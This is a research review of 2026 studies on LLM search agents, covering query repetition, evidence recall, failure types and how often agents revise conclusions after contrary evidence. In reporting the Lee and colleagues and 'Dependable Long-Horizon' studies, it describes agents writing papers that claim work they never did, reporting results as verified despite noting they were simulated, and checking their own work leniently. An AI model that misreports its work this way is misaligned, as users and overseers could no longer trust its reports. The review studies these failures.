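Search results changed faster than query wording, so a modest edit to a query can bring in mostly new documents. Agents rarely broadened their queries. Repeats made up a third of query changes in sessions that sought a fact, rising to 43% by the ninth step, but only 18% in sessions that called for reasoning.

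The rising repetition does not necessarily mean that agents are getting stuck, because some repeats may be deliberate checks, as Ning and colleagues point out. The logs also contain no record of whether the agents' answers were right, so linking variety to quality requires a benchmark with known answers.

### Six agents on the same 830 questions

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed test in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. They ran six open-weight models on all 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark with human-labelled evidence. Every model used the same harness, could take up to 128 turns, and had the same search tool, which returned five results per query. GPT-4o judged the final answers. Some of these models now have newer versions, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

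In the table below, recall is the average share of answer-bearing documents that the agent's searches returned. A jump is a query that shares less than 25% of its words with the previous one, and a repeat shares at least 85%.

| Agent | Accuracy | Recall | Median searches | Jumps | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 47.5% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 70.1% | 0.8% |
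| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 55.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 44.1% | 0.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 58.3% | 1.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 46.6% | 5.0% |

The most accurate agent searched least, and the least accurate searched most. Accuracy also isn't closely related to how often an agent jumped. GLM 5.1 and gpt-oss-120b jumped about equally often, but their accuracy differs by 36 points. Accuracy correlates at r = 0.99 with the share of labelled evidence an agent had found by its 25th search, but at only r = 0.16 with the amount of text it had accumulated by the end of the run.

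The correlation of 0.99 is based on only six agents. Liu and colleagues report an interval of 0.96 to 1.00, but they computed it by resampling the questions, so it does not cover the uncertainty from having so few agents. The correlation may also arise because better models are better at both finding evidence and using it.

For that reason, they also compared agents within each question. They pooled 4,919 usable trajectories and fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each question. The results for each trait follow.

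- **Recall** had by far the strongest link with correctness. An increase of one standard deviation went with a 30-point higher chance of a right answer.
- **Jumps to a new angle** had no detectable effect in any version of the analysis.
- **Repeats** went with missed evidence. An increase of one standard deviation lowered the chance of finding an answer-bearing document by 1.9 points. Once the regression also included recall, repeats had no remaining link with correctness.
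- **Several queries in one turn** went with a gain of 2 to 4 points per standard deviation, even after allowing for recall and for general differences between agents.

Repeated queries may still be harmful, even though their effect lost significance once recall was in the regression. If a repeat hurts only by taking the place of a query that might have found the evidence, controlling for recall should remove its effect. A better reason to doubt the harm is that the effect also lost significance when the regression allowed for general differences between agents. Only gpt-oss-120b repeated itself often, so the apparent harm may largely reflect one weak model.

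Recall is useful to measure, but part of its link with accuracy is close to true by definition. On the 366 questions where some agents found a document containing the answer and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. This gap is partly expected, because an agent that never sees such a document can hardly be right except from memory. Knowing the answer can also raise recall. An agent that has already worked out the answer from other clues may search for it by name to confirm it, and that search will return the documents that count towards recall. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate skilful searching from searching guided by what the model already knows.

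### Why long searches often end in wrong answers

When agents disagreed on a question, the ones that got it right made 14 fewer searches on average. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the opposite for code, where the agents that solved a given task took slightly more steps than those that failed. The difference makes sense, since a search agent can stop as soon as it finds the answer, whereas an agent that has found a bug still has to fix it and test the fix.

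The timing of the evidence supports this explanation. Depending on the agent, between 78% and 94% of searches added no new evidence, and agents found most of their evidence early. Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as right ones, but their last useful search came only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later than in right runs, and the searches after that found nothing new. Liu and colleagues think the agent keeps searching because it has not found the answer.

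In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues sampled several attempts by the same model at each question and kept the answer from the attempt with the fewest tool calls. This raised accuracy from 12.0% for single attempts to 24.8%, compared with 18.8% for taking the most common answer. So a short run is a sign of success even among one model's attempts at the same question.

This does not mean that agents should have smaller budgets, because the same agent became more accurate as its designers raised the maximum number of tool calls. A larger budget lets an agent finish questions that need many searches, even though the attempts that use the most searches on any one question are often the ones going badly. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. This estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that stopping early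 would never change a right answer.

### Retrieval gaps and utilization gaps

More searching can help with only some kinds of failure. Liu and colleagues divide wrong answers into **retrieval gaps**, where the agent's searches never returned a document containing the answer, and **utilization gaps**, where the searches returned at least one such document. They count runs that ended without an answer as wrong and classify them the same way.

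For five of the six agents, retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, they made up 48%, and utilization gaps made up the other 52%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy as Kimi but more retrieval gaps than utilization gaps, so the two would benefit from different fixes.

The shares depend on whether unfinished runs are counted. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because the accumulated text exceeded the model's context window. When only completed runs are counted, Tongyi DeepResearch's share of retrieval gaps falls from 57% to 39%, and Kimi's from 48% to 24%.

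More than half of each agent's retrieval gaps were complete misses, in which no search returned even a partly relevant document. A different kind of search ought to help most in these cases. All six agents used the same search tool, so the 27-point spread in their recall must come from how they used it. Liu and colleagues attribute the spread to the agents' queries. The weaker agents could in principle have found much of what they missed.

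Utilization gaps have more mixed causes. Some are failures of reasoning, including when an agent has the right passage but keeps a wrong answer. In others, the searches returned only some of the documents containing the answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that some are only formatting differences, because up to a fifth of an agent's wrong answers closely matched the right one character by character. But this test is crude. It rates "1931" and "1934" as 75% similar, which would make a wrong date look like a formatting error. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the labelled evidence directly, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, so even perfect retrieval would leave some errors.

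*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of better queries closing one gap but not the other. Each of its 540 questions described a scientific paper that the agent had to identify. In one condition, the agent was instructed to use the full question as its query every time. In another, it wrote short keyword queries and could change them as it went.

| | Full question as query | Changing keyword queries |
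|---|---|---|
| Target paper appeared in the results | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Correct answer | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Wrong answer, with the target in the results but never opened | 12.4% | 51.3% |

Keyword queries increased the share of questions for which the right paper appeared in the search results by 50 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 7 points. In most of the remaining failures, the paper was in the agent's results but the agent never opened it. A result list could hold up to 200 papers, so the right paper could appear without ranking highly. But even when it first appeared among the top five results, the agent failed to open it afterwards 47% of the time.

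Li and Zhao then required the agent to look inside a candidate paper after every search before it could search again or answer. The agent made 27.4% more calls to read papers but opened the target paper on only 199 questions, up from 191. Most of the extra reading was of the wrong papers. Accuracy stayed at 24.6%, as the agent gained 60 correct answers and lost 60. Li and Zhao could not confirm that the same model version was used in every condition, so small differences between conditions may not be reliable. A version change is less likely to explain the contrast between the large gain in exposure and the small gain in accuracy.

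### Two questions on which opposite styles won

Average effects can hide that a search habit helps on one question and hurts on another. GLM 5.1 tends to settle on a candidate early and check it, while Kimi K2.6 searches across many possibilities. GLM was right and Kimi wrong on 109 of the 830 questions, and the reverse was true on 68. Liu and colleagues describe one question of each kind.

The first question required identifying the author of a 2020 article. This author had been interviewed by the co-creator of an audio work selected for the Tribeca festival. GLM looked for the interviewer first, used that to identify the author, and reached the answer after 37 searches without repeating itself. Kimi guessed at later parts of the puzzle and switched to a new approach 54 times. After 90 searches, it had found neither the author nor the answer.

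The second task was to identify a state bird from clues that included the height of a building in the state capital, the rate of population growth, the year of the governor's marriage and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. Kimi listed candidate states and capitals, tested them against the clues, and arrived at Idaho and the mountain bluebird after 37 searches. GLM took the border clue to mean that the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, made every other clue fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal after 38 searches.

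Both agents ran almost the same number of searches on the second question, so the number of searches cannot explain the result. Committing early works when the agent can identify the right starting point, and sweeping works when the list of candidates to test is manageable. Two examples are too few to establish how often each situation arises, but they suggest why the share of jumps has no overall effect.

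*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on 1,350 trajectories from five agents. It distinguishes sequential questions, in which one discovery determines what to look for next, from parallel questions, in which each clue can be checked separately. Its software turns each trajectory into a graph that links each search to the later searches and parts of the answer that used its results. In a good run, the graph should form one focused chain if the question is sequential, and should connect the evidence directly to the answer if the question is parallel.

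The score is based on this fit, on whether the question's requirements feed into the answer, and on whether the agent relied on unsupported memory. Within each agent, it separated right from wrong runs with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.86, depending on the set of questions. A predictor based on the number of queries, page visits, length and redundancy did much worse.

Sang and colleagues compared two measures of how well an agent's searches covered a question's requirements, using the sequential questions from BrowseComp. The first counted a requirement as covered if any query mentioned it, and it predicted correct answers no better than guessing (AUC 0.459). The second counted only requirements addressed along the main chain of evidence leading to the answer, and its AUC was 0.764. An agent can therefore search for every part of a question without using what it finds. These figures don't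 hold the question fixed, so easier questions may explain some of the second score's success. That score also penalizes harmless excess, including in one run that reached the right answer through a series of near-duplicate queries.

### Tasks on which more searching goes with better results

Most of the studies so far use questions whose answer is a single name, date or paper. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 203 research tasks drawn from everyday life and work, such as comparing companies or collecting policy data. Each task requires a report, which a judge model checks against about 20 requirements. The 12 systems tested, which include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, are much newer than those in the diagnosis by Liu and colleagues.

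Here, systems that took more steps tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86.2 steps and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11.0 and scored 37.1%. The task plausibly explains this, since an agent that has found one of 20 required facts still has 19 to look for, and further searches can add to its score.

The comparison is between different models, however, and with 12 systems the correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Three developers have both an older and a newer model in the test, and in each case the newer model took more steps and scored higher:

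| Older and newer model | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 12.1 and 39.0 | 41.9% and 56.1% |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 11.0 and 22.3 | 37.1% and 49.2% |
| Hy3 and Hy4 Preview | 31.0 and 40.0 | 38.9% and 49.7% |

The newer models presumably improved in many ways, and taking more steps may be only one of them. Wang, Jin and colleagues note that their comparison does not isolate the effect of additional searches, and that steps include other actions, such as running code. With only a few systems in a ranking, the direction of the correlation can depend on which models are included. For example, GLM 5.1 did well with relatively little work on one benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Sol did well with a lot of work on the other.

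Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Search*, offer better evidence that redirecting a search can help, because they changed the harness and kept the model the same. In their system, one role proposes searches, another decides what to save, and a third checks whether the saved evidence supports an answer before the run may end. After at most five searches in a row, the system must review what it has found and either change direction or propose to stop. Its later queries stayed different from its first, while those of several other systems drifted back towards their original wording.

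With gpt-oss-20b as the model, the final set of documents on BrowseComp-Plus contained 57.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 29.9% for the best competing harness. Removing the component that plans new directions lowered the 57.8% figure by 5.2 points, and removing the check before stopping lowered it by 5.7. Removing the component that manages saved evidence lowered it the most, by 13.1 points, so much of the advantage comes from keeping track of documents.

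The check before stopping shows both the value of further searching and its limits. In 1,667 cases, the checker blocked a run from ending while documents that directly supported the answer were still missing. Further searching found at least one of them in 347 of those cases (about a fifth). In another 1,277 cases, the checker blocked the run although the searches had already returned all of those documents, so the agent needed to use the evidence better.

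Coverage of the evidence also kept rising late in the run, from 39.8% at turn 12 to 65.6% at turn 32, which seems to contradict the finding that evidence arrives early or never. Part of the rise may come from how documents were counted. Coverage was close to zero until turn 4, which suggests that a document counted only once the system had saved it. But a better harness may also be able to prevent the early plateau seen in other agents. Gains in final answers were smaller than gains in recall, though Wang, Ji and colleagues measured the two on different benchmarks. On three sets of multi-step questions, the system gave exactly correct answers 0.9 to 7.0 percentage points more often than the best competing system with the same model.

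For some tasks, variety is part of what the user wants. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had ten models produce 45,000 research ideas on 15 machine learning topics. Some prompts included eight retrieved papers, chosen by one of five methods, and others included none. The models did not search for themselves, which makes the effect of the papers easier to isolate.

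Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas generated without any papers. With four of the five retrieval methods, pooling ideas based on different sets of papers gave 10.2% to 18.1% more diversity than using no papers. In a closer analysis of five topics, 79.3% of the ideas drew mainly on one or two of the eight papers. Adding more papers to a single prompt may therefore increase variety less than starting again with different ones.

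Average quality and novelty changed much less than diversity. The judge model may have missed some real improvement in quality, since its quality scores correlated at only 0.31 with human ratings on a sample of 20 ideas. In newer versions of the four models in the main comparison, retrieval no longer increased diversity on average, mainly because the models had become more varied without it.

### Do the new queries find new evidence?

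The kind of task and the choice of models explain some of the disagreement between these studies. The remaining issue is whether a new query returns anything useful. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, examined this search by search for seven agents on three document collections. They compared how well several signals identified the searches that returned a new relevant document. Document novelty did best on average, and the difference between consecutive queries did worst.

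Document novelty has a built-in advantage, because a search that returns only documents the agent has already seen cannot return a new relevant one. The result is still useful in practice because an auditor can compute novelty without labels, and rewording a query does not raise it if the search returns the same pages.

Soudani and colleagues then built a controller that monitors these signals and can let the agent continue, give it a substantially different query, or tell it to stop and answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agents made an average of 14 fewer searches, and their accuracy rose by an average of 3 percentage points. Tongyi DeepResearch improved the most, from 37.9% to 47.9%, while its searches fell from 78 to 34. One agent, AgentCPM-Explore, lost 0.8 points.

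Some of the improvement may come from outside help. The controller ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model than some of the agents used, and on this benchmark it also had a human-written list of what each question required. But two agents that also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about 3.5 points each.

The controller also lengthened some runs. AgentCPM-Report had been stopping too early, and with the controller it made 18 searches per question instead of 14. Its recall rose from 18.6% to 30.5%, but its accuracy rose only from 11.7% to 12.0%.

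## How often do agents revise their conclusions when the evidence turns against them?

Agents often keep a conclusion that evidence in their own logs contradicts, but there is no reliable overall figure for how often. In one large study, agents revised a conclusion after it was refuted in 26% of all runs, but that total includes runs in which nothing contradicted the agent. In a smaller experiment that reversed the evidence, current agents followed the reversed evidence about 60% of the time. In several studies, agents mentioned a problem and carried on regardless, so studies need to count noticing a problem separately from acting on it.

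### How researchers detect a revision

Searching a log for phrases such as "I was wrong" would miss unannounced changes of mind . Ríos-García and colleagues instead turn each trajectory into a graph. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the log in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labels the parts of each message:

- **Hypothesis:** a revisable claim about the answer.
- **Test:** an action that seeks information, such as running a simulation.
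- **Evidence:** whatever the tool returns.
- **Judgment:** an interpretation of the evidence.
- **Commitment:** settling on an answer that the evidence does not yet fully support.

In a second pass, the same model links these items. A link can record that a test addresses a hypothesis, that a judgment contradicts a hypothesis, or that a later hypothesis updates an earlier one. Every label and link must come with a supporting quotation from the log.

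In one run in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out the structure of an unknown molecule from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester and did not revise that answer when the evidence turned against it.

| What happened | Label | Link |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposed the isopropyl ester | Hypothesis | |
| It simulated the spectrum of that molecule | Test | Produced the evidence below |
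| One simulated signal came from six hydrogen atoms, but the matching measured signal came from three | Evidence | Informed the judgment below |
| The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" | Judgment | Contradicted the hypothesis |
| No new hypothesis followed | | **Missing update** |
| The agent submitted the isopropyl ester, noting that simulations can have errors | Commitment | |

The agent's explanation is weak. A simulation can easily get a signal's position slightly wrong, but the number of hydrogen atoms follows directly from the proposed structure.

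Three experts reviewed the graphs of 25 runs and agreed with the model's labels and links 95.7% of the time. This figure mainly measures the accuracy of what the model put on the graph, not how often it left out a link that marks an update. The model was instructed to omit a link when uncertain. It also processed only 20 messages at a time, so it could easily miss an update to a much earlier hypothesis. Both practices probably inflate the number of runs that appear to contain no revision.

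### What the 68%, 71% and 26% measure

Ríos-García and colleagues collected more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Some domains, such as molecular simulation, mostly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, while others, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution, require it to form and test hypotheses. The three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, all well behind the best models of December 2026. The figures on revision come from a sample of 626 runs.

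| Pattern | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No hypothesis ever updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | Not given | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The 68% is the share of runs with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Every tool output counts as evidence, however routine. The rate ranged from 60% in domains that require testing hypotheses to 82% in domains where agents mostly follow a known procedure. The 71% includes runs that had nothing to revise.

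The 26% figure has a similar problem, because an agent can revise after a refutation only if a refutation occurs. The paper does not report the share of contradicted hypotheses that agents went on to revise, which would be more useful. In the table, revision after a refutation was clearly more common than an unresolved contradiction for every model except GPT-4o. One run can contain both, so we can't calculate that share from these figures, but they suggest that agents did respond to many of the contradictions they recognised.

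The paper's figures for how often agents revise their conclusions after refutation are also inconsistent. The appendix on reasoning opens with rates of 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the detailed table gives 41% and 21%.

The paper does not test, in its main results or its appendices on performance and reasoning, whether runs with these patterns succeed more or less often. Comparing the models doesn't settle the question, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful and revised most often but also had the highest share of runs with unused evidence. The paper finds that a model's reasoning ability predicts success, accounting for 41.4% of the explained variation, compared with 1.5% for the harness. But it measures that ability with separate quiz questions, so the result does not show that revising helps.

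### Giving an agent someone else's reasoning

For their experiment with inserted reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues chose tasks that agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A new agent inherited steps from an earlier successful or failed run, either the first one or two or all but the last one or two. The software repeated the tool calls from those steps so that the new agent continued from a real intermediate state.

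In a machine learning task with a well-defined procedure, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise the success rate. In identifying ions and molecular structures, the success rate rose only when the agent started with nearly the whole successful run, with most of the work already done.

The failed runs are more relevant to revision. When agents working on ions or molecular structures inherited nearly all of a failed run, they succeeded at most 12% of the time. In the machine learning task, success stayed at 40% or higher. Ríos-García and colleagues infer that wrong reasoning anchors the agent. That is plausible, but starting again may also have been difficult, because the ion task provides a limited sample and the repeated tests would have used up some of it.

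According to the paper's abstract, the poor reasoning patterns persist even after agents receive a nearly complete successful run. The reported results for this experiment are success rates, which do not show whether the agents reasoned or revised differently.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

A log records how an agent responded to the evidence it had, but not how it would have responded to different evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) therefore edited the data and ran the same agents on each version. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with a dataset that supports one answer.

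One question is which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a human tendon. The answer is PECAM1, and the wrong options include PAX7.

| Version of the data | Edit | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless edit | Reorder the cells and genes | PECAM1 |
| Evidence withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None |
| Evidence reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 | PAX7 |

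*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains that formal theories of belief change distinguish *contraction*, which drops a belief without adopting its opposite, from *revision*. Of the two harmful edits, withdrawing evidence should lead to contraction and reversing it to revision.

The main results cover Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. They were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. Harmless edits changed their answers no more often than repeating the run did.

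When evidence was withdrawn, agents said in 35% of runs that they could not answer the question from the data, but in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting". In the tendon example, Opus 5.5 reported that PECAM1 was missing from the dataset and then chose it as "the only option left".

The answer format explains much of this, because the agents had to pick one of the listed options. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, agents chose it in 57% of the runs where evidence had been withdrawn and in none of the runs with intact data. The credit agents received for the original answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. An auditor who saw only the forced answers would have underestimated how often agents recognised that the data were insufficient.

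When the evidence was reversed, the data supported a specific new answer, so the format can't explain why some agents kept their original one. Agents switched to the new answer in 61% of runs and kept the original in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept it, they never mentioned a conflict, although they claimed full support from the data in only 13% of cases.

Keeping the original answer can be reasonable. When Zhang and Li moved the activity of the gene RHO from the eye's rod cells to its cone cells, Sonnet 5 concluded that the column looked mislabelled and answered "rods" from known biology. A biologist might well do the same. But agents were only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types (67%).

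To test whether prior knowledge was keeping agents from following the evidence, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. Agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Evidently they could read the data, but their knowledge of the named genes had often overridden it. Removing the names also removes other clues, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

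Zhang and Li combine these tests into *evidence-grounded accuracy*. An agent earns credit only if it answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or flags the problem when the evidence disappears, and follows the evidence when it reverses. The Claude models' average falls from 95% to 41% on this measure. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate, scores highest at 56%, compared with 35% for Opus 5.5 and 31% for Sonnet 5. Haiku leads partly because it changes its answer when the evidence disappears, without saying that anything is missing.

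A process audit can also miss such failures. Zhang and Li gave an LLM judge the original answer key and the agents' logs, without telling it about the edits. The judge had only a 0.12 chance of scoring a run that followed the reversed data above one that did not. This rose to 0.83 when they told the judge to grade whether the agent's own analysis supported its answer.

The estimates are imprecise because the experiment used only 18 questions. Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence in 59% of runs, with a 95% interval from 39% to 80%. Agents saw each version of the data in a new run, so none had to abandon a conclusion it had reached earlier in the same run. The experiment measures whether evidence can overcome what a model learned in training, which is related to revising a conclusion during a run but may be easier or harder to do.

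### Noticing a problem and carrying on

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines individual runs that went wrong. In 68 of them, or 72% of the sample, the log contained evidence against the error before the error's effects became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged, and in 41 no agent mentioned it. In one case, an agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

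These figures don't measure how often agents in general fail to revise their conclusions, because the sample probably leaves out runs in which an agent caught its error early. In this sample, agents failed to mention the contrary evidence about twice as often as they noted it without acting on it. The two failures may need different remedies, since an agent that overlooks evidence needs help finding it, while one that has acknowledged it needs a reason to stop.

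In the same study, agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem came back in another form. Counting every new plan as a revision would therefore overstate how often these agents revised their conclusions.

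Agents can also acknowledge unfavorable results without revisiting their earlier work. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open research problems, most of them from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. Each agent had to write a follow-up to an existing paper and meet conditions the scientist had set. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times to let them improve their work. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions.

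The researchers read 64 of the trajectories. In 34, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In one example, GPT-5.6-Sol's method beat the baseline on one split of the data but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. The agent did considerable further work, acknowledged that the method also missed its efficiency target and performed worse on all three additional materials, and then wrote the paper.

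In this example the agent updated its belief about the method but not its plan. Lee and colleagues accept that reporting a negative result is good scientific practice, and object only that the agent stopped pursuing a goal that its instructions required. Documenting the shortfall was better than hiding it. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, often because the paper claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that the agent's own records contradicted.

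The study cannot show whether going back would have helped, because it had no fully successful submissions for comparison. For any given agent, longer runs did not tend to score higher. The researchers found a more common fault, lenient self-checking, in 58 of the 64 trajectories. An agent that checks its work too leniently may never discover that it has something to revise.

### Can hidden states reveal premature commitment?

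An agent might also fail to revise because it settled on one interpretation too early. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. If an agent attempts the same question several times and its hidden states at step 4 are nearly identical across runs, the runs have converged by that point.

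The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B attempt each of 100 questions ten times, with some randomness in its choices. They then averaged the similarity over every pair of runs:

similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j,

where hᵢ is the hidden state of run i at the chosen step. The cosine is 1 when two states point in exactly the same direction, and ten runs give 45 pairs. Mehta and Datta compared this number with how much the runs varied in length, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. A negative correlation means that questions with more similar hidden states had runs of more consistent length.

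| Model | Questions | Step | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3-Medium | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | StrategyQA | 3 | −0.83 |

The effects are consistent in direction, but their sizes are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the network layer, and in some cases the step, after seeing the results. All three models are also old.

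Overlap in retrieved text is a simpler explanation for much of the link, because runs that retrieve the same documents will tend to have similar hidden states and lengths. For Llama on HotpotQA, this overlap predicted consistency better than the hidden states did (r = −0.63), and controlling for it removed the hidden-state correlation. The hidden-state correlation was −0.57 on easy questions but only −0.02 on hard ones, where premature commitment would presumably matter more.

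The measure also does not separate good commitments from bad ones. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions that the agent usually got right and 0.932 for those on which it consistently gave the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting a correction. They measured whether repeated runs settle into similar behaviour, which should also happen when an agent has found the right answer.

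They also told the agent at step 3 to commit to a strategy. Its run lengths varied 28% less than when it received neutral text of the same length. Compared with the unmodified agent, the reduction was 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% without it, so there is no sign that the instruction improved accuracy.

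### Making agents record their beliefs

Revision would be easier to audit if agents stated what they believed and how strongly. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents a harness for this called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported once the probability reaches 0.8 or refuted once it falls to 0.2, and the registry keeps every change.

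In one task, the agent had to explain which crystal structures a simulation model favoured for a family of compounds. It proposed an electronic effect as the cause, with a probability of 0.50, which the evidence lowered to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. The registry records both reversals, so an auditor doesn't have to infer them from the agent's prose.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with a planning agent that used the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same scientific tools. They ran each agent three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. The agent with the protocol followed recorded evidence with a belief update 78% of the time.

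Part of this contrast comes from how updates were recorded. The protocol gives its agent a tool for updating beliefs, and each successful use counts as an update. The planning agent had no such tool, so a language model had to find any updates in its free text. A score of zero therefore means that the planning agent stated no updates explicitly, but it may still have changed its mind. Takahara and Mizoguchi do not compare the quality of the two agents' final reports, so it is unknown whether the recorded revisions led to better conclusions.

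The agent also sets its own probabilities and judges whether its own evidence is trustworthy. Across the three tasks, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for good hypotheses, or may have tested those hypotheses too leniently. The first explanation has some support, because hypotheses that combined earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, and the agent could combine hypotheses only after attaching evidence to them.

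## Does revising a conclusion make the final answer better?

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so the same habit can help one agent and hurt another. Let a be the share of answers that are right before any revision. The repair rate R is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the spoiling rate D is the share of right answers that become wrong. Then

net gain = (1 − a) × R − a × D.

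Suppose a weak agent and a strong agent both second-guess themselves in a way that repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. On 100 questions, the result is:

| | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 30 | 14 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 41 |
| Strong agent | 90 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 83 |

The weak agent gains 11 points and the strong agent loses 7. Second-guessing leaves accuracy unchanged when the agent's initial accuracy, a, equals R / (R + D), which is two-thirds here. At these rates, it lowers the accuracy of any agent that starts above two-thirds.

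In practice, how often an agent corrects a wrong answer depends heavily on what it learns between its first answer and its last. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave models passages after they had confidently stated a wrong answer. The models corrected themselves about 84% of the time when the passages contained the right answer, and less than 1% of the time when the passages were on topic but didn't contain it.

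None of the main studies of varied searching or revision, the traits that auditors reward, directly tests how both relate to the quality of the result in the same runs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured how varied agents' searches were but did not track changes of mind, while Ríos-García and colleagues tracked changes of mind but not search variety. The process score in *MiroEval* covers both breadth of research and refinement of conclusions, but mixes them with other qualities. Pagadala and colleagues come closest, because they changed what agents retrieved and measured whether the agents then corrected an error, but they did not score how varied the searches were.

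### How often do models repair or spoil their own answers?

According to *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models correct their own reasoning unreliably without outside feedback and sometimes abandon right answers. Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models did better when told where the error was. Kumar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves.

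Guo and colleagues report repair and spoiling rates for eleven newer models on 400 rebus puzzles, which are pictures that encode a word or phrase. In one puzzle, the letters M and A sit inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first considered "man-in-the-moon", then sounded out "M and A in E" and arrived at "Maine". The models had no search tools, so any revision came from looking at the same picture again.

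The researchers compared the first answer that a model clearly favoured with its final answer. Five of the models show how much the rates vary:

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 23 of 101 | 6 of 101 | 8.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 14 of 216 | 2 of 37 | 4.7 points |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5% | 9 of 230 | 3 of 27 | 2.3 points |
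| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 85.6% | 3 of 19 | 2 of 113 | 0.8 points |
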